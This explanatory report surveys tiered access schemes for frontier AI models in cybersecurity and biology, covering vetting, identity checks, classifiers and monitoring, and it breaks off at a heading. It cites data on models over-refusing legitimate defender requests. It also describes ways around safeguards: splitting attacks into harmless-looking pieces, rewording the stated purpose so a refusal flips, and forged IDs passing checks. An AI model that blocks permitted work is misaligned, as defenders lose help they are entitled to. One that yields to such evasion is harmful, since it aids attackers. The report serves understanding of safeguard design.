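# Tiered access to powerful AI models: how vetting, credentials, monitoring and other safeguards set a user's access level

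## What is tiered access, and why do developers use it?

Tiered access means that a developer offers a powerful AI model at several levels. The general public gets the model with strict safeguards. Users the developer has vetted, mostly organisations, get it with some of those safeguards relaxed, and occasionally get a model that nobody else can use. A scheme in which a developer vets applicants and gives a higher level to those it approves is called a trusted access programme. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make the Claude and GPT models, both ran such programmes for cybersecurity work.

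Developers use tiered access because the same help can protect people or harm them, depending on who receives it. This dual-use problem is severe in cybersecurity because defenders have to study attacks, and often build them, to stop them.

### One request, two kinds of asker

In December 2025 the maintainers of React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, announced a critical flaw (CVE-2025-55182) that lets an attacker run commands on somebody else's server. A security engineer who has just installed the patch might ask a model for a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, so she can test whether her own server is still vulnerable. A criminal might ask for the same program to attack servers that haven't been patched. The two requests can be identical, and so can the code the model writes in response.

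OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) uses this flaw as an example. The public version of GPT-5.5 declined to write the exploit and offered safer alternatives, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a vetted defender, the same model produced a deliberately vulnerable server, an exploit script and instructions. When the next prompt asked for a test of the exploit on a live target, GPT-5.5 declined even for the vetted defender. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version in limited preview, went ahead. OpenAI picked these examples to explain its own scheme, so they show how the models are meant to behave, not how reliably they do so.

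With a single setting for everyone, OpenAI would have had to either restrict the engineer or give the criminal the same access. Both options do harm. In one case of misuse by attackers, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI agents to infiltrate roughly 30 targets, and the agents handled most of the tactical work, according to a 2025 Anthropic disclosure described in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026).

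The harm to defenders is easier to measure. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2024 on 2,390 legitimate prompts from an American college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, 43.8% of those about hardening a system against attack, and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. The study counted vague, watered-down answers as refusals, which raises these rates, and results for models this old may not apply to current ones. But in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) still described high refusal rates for defenders across the leading systems.

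Telling the model that her work is authorised may not help the engineer, since such claims seemed to make refusals more likely in the competition data. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation ("I'm on the blue team") and 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, because a model that responds inconsistently to borderline prompts will accept a few on any second try. Still, there are reasonable grounds for a model to distrust the claim, because attackers can and do make it too.

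Stated purpose is also unreliable in the other direction. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests that differed only in the preamble. Both asked the model to search a company's cloud storage for files that look like passwords, then wipe the logs. All three models refused one request and complied with the other.

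They propose ignoring the preamble and judging the technical substance by how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm could follow, how much expertise it replaces, how much it helps defence, and how often legitimate users ask for it. They illustrate the first criterion with requests about a private codebase. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, scanning it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little, and writing an exploit for whatever turns up contributes a lot. Finding targets on the internet and running the exploit against them is close to a complete attack.

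This would make refusals more consistent and would probably spare defenders many of the more unreasonable ones. But the same limit would still apply to everyone. The exploit request is on the third of four rungs, and wherever the developer sets the limit, the model will treat the engineer and the criminal alike. Linder and colleagues also concede that an attacker can split a job into small requests that each look harmless. To tell the engineer from the criminal, the developer needs evidence from outside the conversation.

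### What a tier is made of

An access tier gives everyone who meets its conditions a particular safeguard setting. The conditions concern the user (who they are, what work they do) and the deployment (which account, which software, whose systems).

Access can depend on how the model is deployed as well as who is using it. Anthropic's current scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, by default covers only work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure, plus independent bug hunting. A security firm needs separate approval to use the same access for clients. According to OpenAI, even an approved user's request gets the standard safeguards under its scheme unless an administrator has enabled the relaxed setting and it is active for that request. An approved engineer who uses an account without that setting therefore gets the same safeguards as the general public.

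Users with relaxed safeguards still face restrictions. Anthropic relaxes only its cyber safeguards, not those for fields like biology, and it prohibits some activities in every tier, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

A tier can change three things that people often confuse: which model the user can reach, how readily that model refuses requests, and which classifiers are running. A classifier is an automated filter, separate from the model, that screens requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. A developer can switch off a classifier for a particular account, but a model's tendency to refuse comes from its training, so a large change to it usually means training and releasing a different version.

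The difference between tiers can be large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them with its filters on and 2.0% with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

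Removing the filters made almost no difference on requests like these, because the model refused anyway. The filters may still matter on other requests, since the test consists of the hardest cases. OpenAI says they block legitimate defenders on more ordinary work, so removing them could help there. The phrase "reduced safeguards" is therefore too vague for a customer to know what they are getting.

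Developers can also set which models a user can access separately from how readily those models refuse. In the tier table that OpenAI published late in 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra is available below the top tier with standard safeguards and refuses less only in the top tier, while GPT-5.6-Cyber is available only in the top tier. A specialised model isn't necessarily more capable. OpenAI said it trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not to be significantly more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which followed three months later, was trained to be both.

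Tiered access is largely separate from the paid "usage tiers" that the same companies advertise. Under OpenAI's *Rate limits*, an organisation moves automatically through the Build, Launch and Grow tiers as it buys $5, $100 and then $500 of credit, and each step raises its usage limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes a similar system, with monthly spending caps that run from $500 to $200,000. A customer in the highest tier can send far more requests per minute, but the model will still refuse the same ones. Payment can affect access, since Anthropic offers its cyber programme only on paid plans, but OpenAI states that a purchase doesn't guarantee trusted access.

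### The safeguards, briefly

In the rest of this report, "safeguard" means any measure that makes misuse less likely or less harmful. Refusals and classifiers are the ones users notice, but most others act before or after a request.

Before granting access, the developer vets applicants by checking who they are, what work they do and whether they are authorised to do it. Applicants support each claim with a credential, such as an identity document, a company registration or a professional certificate. "Credential" also means the key or login that later proves a request comes from the approved user. Account security is meant to stop anyone else from using that login, for instance by requiring a hardware security key, which a fake login page can't easily capture. Developers can't inspect everything themselves, so for some controls they accept an attestation, the customer's formal statement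 that the control is in place.

Once users have access, the developer can monitor how they use the model. Simple monitoring checks each request separately. Cross-session monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, sessions or accounts, which can help detect an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. It requires the developer to keep what users write for some time, which many businesses don't want. Some have a zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement, under which the developer keeps neither their prompts nor the model's answers after processing.

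Limits on use restrict what an approved user may do. For example, the developer may confine the work to systems the user owns or has permission to test, or cap how many people share the access. Finally, withdrawal means that the developer narrows or ends access when something looks wrong.

Each of these safeguards fails to stop some harmful attempts, and the share it misses is called its miss rate. The protection that several safeguards give together depends on whether they fail independently.

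When a customer can't accept a safeguard that its tier requires, the developer may agree to a compensating control, which is a different safeguard that has been shown to protect equally well. In the GPT-5.5 programme, for example, OpenAI required individuals with the most permissive access to turn on its Advanced Account Security feature, but let organisations attest instead that their single sign-on system (one company login for many services) resisted phishing. The substitute is reasonable, but it is doubtful whether an attestation shows equal protection, because OpenAI doesn't have to inspect the login system.

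### How the idea became practice

The principle is older than the current programmes. *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) named it and set out a theory of it. At the time, AI researchers mostly argued about whether to publish the model, the code, or neither. Shevlane, then at Oxford, pointed out that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without holding a copy. A developer can therefore let people use a model in limited ways without giving it to them.

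Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be technical or procedural. For example, a developer who doesn't want its model making medical diagnoses could remove medicine from the training data, or turn away applicants who plan to diagnose people. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Both kinds are much easier to maintain if the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor use and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Once a developer has released a model for download, it can't enforce access tiers on the copies, because it can't recall them and users can retrain them to refuse nothing.

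Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an online service to approved users. He noted that the motive was partly commercial.

In 2025 a proposal called differential access carried the idea into cybersecurity and changed its emphasis. Structured access was chiefly about preventing harm. Differential access aims to give defenders a head start, on the argument that attackers will get similar abilities sooner or later by stealing models, building their own or using open ones, and that a developer who shuts everybody out leaves defenders unprepared for that day. The proposal sets out three approaches along a scale of risk:

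- Promote access, for weaker capabilities: release them widely and push defenders to adopt them.
- Manage access, for the middle of the range: control distribution, and give more to users who are better able to handle it.
- Deny by default, for the most dangerous: admit a select few defenders and nobody else.

To choose an approach to access, a developer would rate the model's cyber skills on a scale from none to those of a well-resourced state, and use the highest score in any area as a proxy for risk. It would then rate defenders by how securely they can handle the model and how much depends on them. In a sample scheme for managed access, makers of operating systems get nearly full access, smaller security firms and researchers can use the model to write proof-of-concept exploits but not to plan a campaign against a named target, and everyone else gets the standard safeguards. One drawback,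 acknowledged in the proposal, is that water utilities, schools and hospitals are attractive targets with weak security, so a scheme that favours organisations with mature security will tend to leave them among the last to get access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) extends the same logic beyond security, with tiers ranging from anonymous use of deliberately limited models to frontier models reserved for vetted organisations.

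Tiered access was fairly theoretical until models became capable enough that developers had to decide who could use them. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. That month it also introduced identity checks for users who wanted fewer refusals on security work. In April Anthropic went further and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations for defensive work, an approach close to deny by default.

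OpenAI judged a similar risk differently. A week later, it was planning to give access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, provided they passed verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

By June, Anthropic was expanding its own access programme. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it announced about 150 more organisations and predicted that hundreds of thousands would eventually need the most advanced tools. It also explained why it hadn't released the model to everyone. A general release would require safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate work, and to its knowledge no developer had yet built them. On this account, tiered access is a substitute for such safeguards.

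Developers may also restrict access because it is profitable. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a formal model of competition in AI markets, treats withholding a top model from most paying customers as a possible source of profit for as long as the model is withheld. It accepts that some such programmes are legitimate safety measures and proposes conditions for identifying them. The events of 2026 don't show which motive applies, since a developer might start with a short list of large, important partners for either reason. A better test is whether a developer publishes its entry conditions and admits the applicants who meet them, including competitors of its existing partners.

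## What do the current tiers allow, and to whom?

The two main cybersecurity programmes, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak, are structured similarly. The lower vetted tier covers the investigation and repair work that most security teams do, and individuals can join it. Higher tiers cover attacks on systems that the user has permission to test, and only organisations can apply. The table is based on the help page that Anthropic updated on 6 October 2026 and OpenAI's page as it stood on 30 November 2026. Both companies revise these pages often.

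| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Cap on approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, no approval | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting security alerts | Anyone | None | No application |
| Claude, Defense Access | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detection of attacks, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
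| Claude, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, development of exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Claude, Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None set |
| Daybreak off (standard) | Threat modelling, secure code review, patching, general defence | Anyone | None | No application |
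| Daybreak Blue | Vulnerability sorting, malware analysis, detection, incident response, checking that patches work | Organisations and adult individuals | None given | None given |
| Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations | None given | None given |

### Anthropic's tiers follow the kind of work

Defense Access is for legitimate security work that Claude's public safeguards interfere with, such as investigating a break-in or taking apart a piece of malware. Anthropic offers it to operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, individual researchers and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in companies' software in return for a reward, as well as to security departments.

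Red Team Access is for people whose main job is to attack systems with permission. They include red teams, which play the attacker against their own organisation or a client, and penetration testers, who try to break into a system by agreement with its owner. In this tier, Claude can help write exploits and other offensive tools. Independent researchers who do the same work can't apply, however good their record, and are limited to Defense Access.

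Specialized Access extends attack testing to systems that many people depend on, such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer infrastructure. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company, and Anthropic says Defense Access suits most such operators. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test these systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

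If an organisation applies for one of the upper tiers but qualifies for a lower one, it gets the lower tier while the review continues. Anyone Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days.

Some activities remain forbidden in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

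The ban on stated malicious intent will mostly catch criminals who carelessly reveal their purpose, since others can leave it out. Anthropic warns that, even for approved users, the model and its classifiers may block some tasks that the user's tier permits.

The engineer in the React example, who wants to check her own patched server, would probably need only Defense Access, which covers confirming that a vulnerability is real. But the program she needs could be the same one a red team would request, and exploit development belongs to Red Team Access. The tier descriptions don't define where confirming a flaw ends and developing an exploit begins, so she may have to try her request to find out whether Defense Access allows it.

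Security firms must meet another set of conditions to use Claude in work for customers, and Anthropic approves each service or product separately. In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and give the customer only finished work they have reviewed. In a "constrained product", customers use a defensive tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

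OpenAI does not allow client work under ordinary Daybreak access and refers firms to a separate partner programme. According to Axios, Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are among the companies that may build OpenAI's models into security products and services.

### OpenAI's tiers also depend on the model

OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most security teams. What either tier gives them depends on the model they choose.

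| Model | Daybreak off | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
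| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

In the Sol series, users need a higher tier to get the same relaxation of safeguards on newer models. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol. With GPT-6.1 Sol, they get fewer refusals only if their organisation also has Red approval, and with GPT-6.2 Sol they need Red itself. A team with only Blue must therefore choose between the newest model with the same safeguards as the public and an older one with relaxed safeguards.

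OpenAI doesn't explain this on its help page. The most likely reason is capability, since a developer may want to know more about a user before relaxing the safeguards on a stronger model. Astra is one of the models for which Blue alone is no longer enough, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI had delayed it after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing.

The restriction could also be a temporary precaution for new releases. In early September, OpenAI's developer reference page *Daybreak Blue* listed only GPT-5.6 Sol under the Blue setting. By the end of November, Blue also relaxed safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This explanation will become more plausible if OpenAI moves GPT-6.2 Sol down to Blue after a successor appears.

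Every Red organisation is eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but OpenAI approves customers for GPT-6 Cyber separately and verifies their security set-up before they can use it. In practice, this is a further, unnamed access level within Red. OpenAI plans to remove the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview from its API, the interface through which software calls a model, on 1 February 2027.

OpenAI has also narrowed who can apply. When it launched the two tiers in August, it said both were available to approved individuals and organisations. By the end of November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although some might hold Red as an exception.

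Each of Anthropic's three tiers includes the same new models: Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A higher tier changes what the models will help with. A bug bounty hunter with Defense Access should therefore be able to use the same Mythos models as a red team, though Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 as available to vetted organisations and doesn't mention individuals.

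Anthropic's design is better for small defenders, but it relies more on safeguards, which have to separate defensive from offensive requests on Anthropic's strongest cyber model. OpenAI avoids part of that problem by not giving Blue users access to its specialised models.

### What a higher tier changes in the answer

In OpenAI's May 2026 comparison involving a React flaw, the public model refused to write the exploit, the model wrote it for a vetted defender, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber would use it on a live target. The comparison used two linked prompts, each answered at only two of the three access levels.

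In the printed answers, a user at the standard level might get no reply from the model, only a notice that the system had flagged the chat and an invitation to apply for trusted access.

When the vetted user asked for the live test, GPT-5.5 instead offered to help identify affected software and draft a plan for checking systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to carry out the attack and collect the results. It then reported a successful test against the practice server, so even the most permissive answer OpenAI published doesn't show a break-in at the named target.

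The live-target prompt included no evidence that the user owned the machine, and the printed answer contains no request for any. At this level, OpenAI relies mostly on vetting and the terms of access, rather than the conversation, to ensure that users have permission. That solves the problem of the unreliable preamble, but a wrong approval then affects every later request.

In its August examples, OpenAI gave the same prompt to several configurations. The prompt asked for a Mac program that would bypass the protection on stored passwords and decrypt a browser's cookies, the small files that can keep a user logged in to websites. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, although it belonged to the Red tier, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied.

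The two Red models differed on more than that prompt. On the internal OpenAI test in which GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of advanced requests, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. Security researchers had complained of persistent refusals from the older model. OpenAI designed and ran the test, and it measures whether a model responds to a request, not how good the answer is. Still, the gap is large enough to show that customers can't tell from the "Red" label alone how much help to expect.

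Anthropic often redirects blocked requests from the public version to a weaker model, a switch it calls a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the public can use Claude Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in software. If they ask it to write an exploit, run a penetration test or look for flaws in compiled programs without the source code, an Opus model takes over and may still give some help.

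### How the programmes reached this form

In 2025, before it had a public programme, Anthropic let a few customers use models whose output its classifiers didn't restrict. It first checked manually whether each organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had good information security.

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026, was a larger version of that idea. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Google, Nvidia, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the partners. Anthropic later wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the aim was to give the partners time to fix vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

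Anthropic's safety documentation, *Claude Fable 5*, describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with additional safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. It restricted access to Mythos 5, which had the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic could therefore set different safeguards for different groups of users, instead of choosing only whether to release the model.

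The US government also helped decide who could have access. Its export controls interrupted the supply of both versions in mid-2026. After the government lifted them, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Turner, a technology reporter, wrote that the company was preparing to restore Fable 5 worldwide. When Mythos 5.1 appeared in September, Anthropic again limited it to US organisations and said it was working with the government to admit more organisations, including some abroad.

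The Cyber Verification Program offered reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, but it had only one level of access, so a team that mostly analysed malware had the same form of access as a team that attacked clients' networks. According to Cycode, a software security company that joined, Anthropic still blocked uses with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware, but could relax its blocks on risky work with clear defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it.

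By 6 October Anthropic had replaced that single level with the three current tiers and added Mythos models to each. In April it had chosen about 50 organisations to use its strongest cyber model. By October an independent researcher could apply for reduced safeguards and expect a decision in two days. When Anthropic announced the expansion in August, it was still using Project Glasswing to bring in those who protect especially important infrastructure.

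The public level had also come to allow more. Fable 5 blocked dual-use cyber work at launch, but Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic estimated that people using its coding tool would run into its cyber safeguards about 60% less often per session. A task that requires vetting one month may need none a few months later, once the developer has more precise filters or decides the task is less dangerous than it thought.

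OpenAI started with broader access and later added narrower levels. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February with identity checks. In the May version, classifiers blocked vetted users of GPT-5.5 less often on work such as malware analysis, but the safeguards still stopped requests to steal passwords, hide inside a network or attack third parties. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure.

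On 10 August OpenAI reorganised this access as Daybreak Blue and Red. Blue removed the separate cyber filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red provided the specialised models. Blue is now more complicated because the GPT-6 family later introduced distinctions between general models.

These choices also matter commercially. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. A firm waiting for Red Team Access may be bidding against one that already has it, so a slow review can lose it work.

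### Security products as another route to the models

Some customers can benefit from a restricted model without being allowed to prompt it. Anthropic argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A user who receives only a patch or a security alert from a product has much less opportunity to do that.

Claude Security, a product for Anthropic's enterprise customers, uses a Mythos model to scan a repository (a store of code) for vulnerabilities. The user selects the repository and receives a list of findings, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. For help writing a patch, the user has to use a model their organisation can already access, and a person must approve every patch.

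The argument holds for steering, but a list of real flaws in someone else's software would also help an attacker, who could ask another model to write the exploits. This route's safety therefore depends on the rule that customers scan only code they own. That rule is hard to apply to open-source software, which anyone can copy into a repository.

OpenAI has a comparable package for Codex, its coding agent. A Daybreak plugin can scan code continuously, investigate findings and prepare patches for review. OpenAI directs teams to Blue or Red for security work outside the plugin.

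### Biology

Biology programmes use the same basic idea, but Anthropic's public safeguards started out much stricter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Requests that triggered a classifier went to Opus 5, which knows less about biology.

Anthropic accepted many false alarms because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and because harmless and harmful biology are hard to tell apart. The blood pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom. A classifier given only the request to isolate a toxin would have little evidence of whether its purpose was medical or harmful.

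In August Anthropic retrained the classifier and reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. As with cybersecurity, the improvement helped the general public more than experts. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. It still passed requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which Anthropic said left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research.

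Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives experts access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The company developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. Other safeguards stay in place, so approval for biology doesn't allow participants to use the models to write software exploits.

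OpenAI has two separate routes for biologists. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of one, for organisations that want to use OpenAI's general models. Permitted work includes vaccine and drug development, public health, genomics, biosafety and supervised teaching. The research must fit the institution's mission, and the organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse of the access.

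The other route leads to GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life-science research. It began as a research preview in April 2026 and opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September, as OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). By late November it had two tiers, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes:

- Discovery is for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. It uses the existing Rosalind 5.5 model.
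- Research is for work at the frontier of biology. It includes GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of approved organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

An organisation in Discovery needs another review before it can move to Research. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research, although Discovery users do more routine work. This may be because OpenAI has checked Research users more thoroughly and so relies less on monitoring them, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

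Individuals can't apply for GPT-Rosalind themselves. Companies and institutions apply through a business agreement, and laboratories at US universities have an academic plan without API access. Approval covers internal work only. OpenAI also pays for some access through *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, an initiative for trusted developers who build tools against biological threats. This resembles the "promote access" part of differential access more than a restriction, although OpenAI still chooses the developers.

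### Other developers and cloud platforms

In June, Axios said frontier AI companies were converging on selective access as a strategy, but the programmes it cited were OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Google, by contrast, was one of the Glasswing partners that received Anthropic's restricted model, and its cloud service also sells access to Claude.

Cloud platforms add their own limits. AWS offers Claude Mythos 5 only as a limited-access preview, citing the model's dual-use nature. On Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models, Anthropic's cyber programme was open in October only to organisations with an exemption from its data retention rules. OpenAI lists one model for each Daybreak tier on Bedrock: GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red. It doesn't offer GPT-Rosalind there. Two customers with the same approval can therefore get different models if they buy access from different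 companies.

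## How does a provider decide that an applicant belongs in a tier?

A developer has to decide on an application before it sees what the applicant does with relaxed safeguards. It has only documents, public records and the applicant's own description of their work, and it can try to establish five things from them.

| What the developer wants to know | Evidence it may ask for | What the evidence leaves open |
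|---|---|---|
| Identity: is this a real person, and the one they claim to be? | Government photo ID, live selfie | The person's work and plans |
| Membership: do they belong to the organisation they name? | Business registration number, company email address, proof that they may act for the company | Whether the organisation is honest, and who else will use the access |
| Competence: can they do this work? | Professional certificates, credits for finding flaws, past reports | What they use the skill for |
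| Authority: may they test these systems? | Confirmation that the owner approves each test, client contracts | Whether they have permission for the next target |
| Intent: what will they do with the access? | A description of the work, acceptance of legal terms, background checks by the employer | Whether they mean what they wrote |

No document proves intent, because a penetration tester who plans to rob a client can have the same passport, employer and certificates as an honest colleague. The developer can only collect evidence that makes bad intent less likely, or that makes acting on it riskier or harder. Someone who has given their real name has more to lose by misusing the model, and a long public record of reporting flaws takes years to build. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls such evidence "trust signals". OpenAI's application form, *Request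 Daybreak Access*, says the company doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This criterion concerns how much defenders in general would gain from an approval and has little to do with trust, so it could favour a browser maker over an equally honest hobbyist. OpenAI has said that it wants clear, objective criteria to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access, and that it wants to automate decisions over time. However, scoring a contribution to the ecosystem objectively is harder than checking a passport.

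### An individual applicant

A bug bounty hunter who applies alone for Defense Access, Anthropic's tier for defensive work, goes through an identity check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona, an identity verification company, runs the check. The applicant needs a physical government document, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots, digital driving licences or student cards. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal.

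The applicant then describes their security work and accepts the programme's terms. Anthropic does not list any certificate or reference that an individual must supply for this tier, although links to public evidence can speed up the review. Anthropic therefore checks the applicant's identity but relies mostly on the applicant's own statements for everything else.

OpenAI's check for individuals is similar. Its general verification rules, set out in *API Organization Verification*, also let each person verify only one account or organisation. This stops someone from using one passport to get several accounts approved, though they could still recruit other people to verify more accounts.

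OpenAI once required little more than proof of identity from individuals at the basic level. In April, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, summarised the arrangement as a photo of a government ID in return for "reduced friction" on security work. By late November, OpenAI also required a paid plan and a hardware security key before applicants could start the identity check. The key protects the account after approval but doesn't help OpenAI judge the applicant.

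Even so, a verified name is useful. If the developer later catches an approved user misusing the model, it can ban the person as well as the email address. It can also check the name against sanctions and warning lists. The trade news site Biometric Update reported in *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* that OpenAI has used Persona to screen new sign-ups against more than 100 such lists. This screening only catches people who are already on a list and apply under their own names.

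### How reliable is an identity check?

A common yardstick is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), in which the American standards agency defines three identity assurance levels (IALs). Each level sets requirements for confirming that a person is who they claim to be:

- IAL1: the checking service confirms that the claimed identity exists and takes basic steps to link it to the applicant.
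- IAL2: the service collects more or stronger evidence, tests more rigorously whether it is genuine, and checks more firmly that it belongs to the applicant. The applicant can still do this remotely.
- IAL3: a trained representative deals directly with the applicant in an on-site session, and the service collects a biometric, such as a facial image or fingerprint.

A photo ID and a live selfie look most like IAL2. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't claim any level on their help pages, and a service has to do more than those two steps to meet any level. Neither company describes an in-person session, so their ordinary checks fall short of IAL3. NIST wrote the guidelines to cover people who use government systems, and AI developers don't have to follow them.

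A higher level would only make the developer more certain of the applicant's identity. Somebody who passes at IAL3 can still be a criminal.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has measured how often remote identity checks go wrong. Its Remote Identity Validation Rally separately tested how well commercial products tell genuine documents from fakes, match a selfie to the photo on a document, and tell a live face from an imitation such as a mask.

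The document checks did badly. One product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Only two products met the limit DHS had set for accepting fakes, and one of them accepted just under 5.7%. Another product rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes.

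The selfie checks did better. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test of 16 vendors' systems with 1,632 volunteers. Ten systems met all the minimum thresholds, and five met the stricter goals. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that some of the others had trouble cropping the face out of the document. In the test of whether a face was live, the best of 18 systems blocked every attack, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

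These rates show which part of the check is likely to be weakest. They don't measure how often Persona makes mistakes, because they depend on the products and fakes that DHS used.

A good selfie check can't make up for a poor document check. The selfie check catches someone who uses another person's genuine passport. But if a forger puts their own photo in a fake passport, the face matches and a live person is in front of the camera, so only the document check can stop them. The product that accepted 13.8% of fakes would let through about one such forger in seven, unless the developer also checked the details against official records.

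The developer's own process can fail too. By August OpenAI had found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts the fault affected. It apologised and told those users to apply again, without promising to restore their access. It didn't explain the fault or say how many accounts it affected.

### A company

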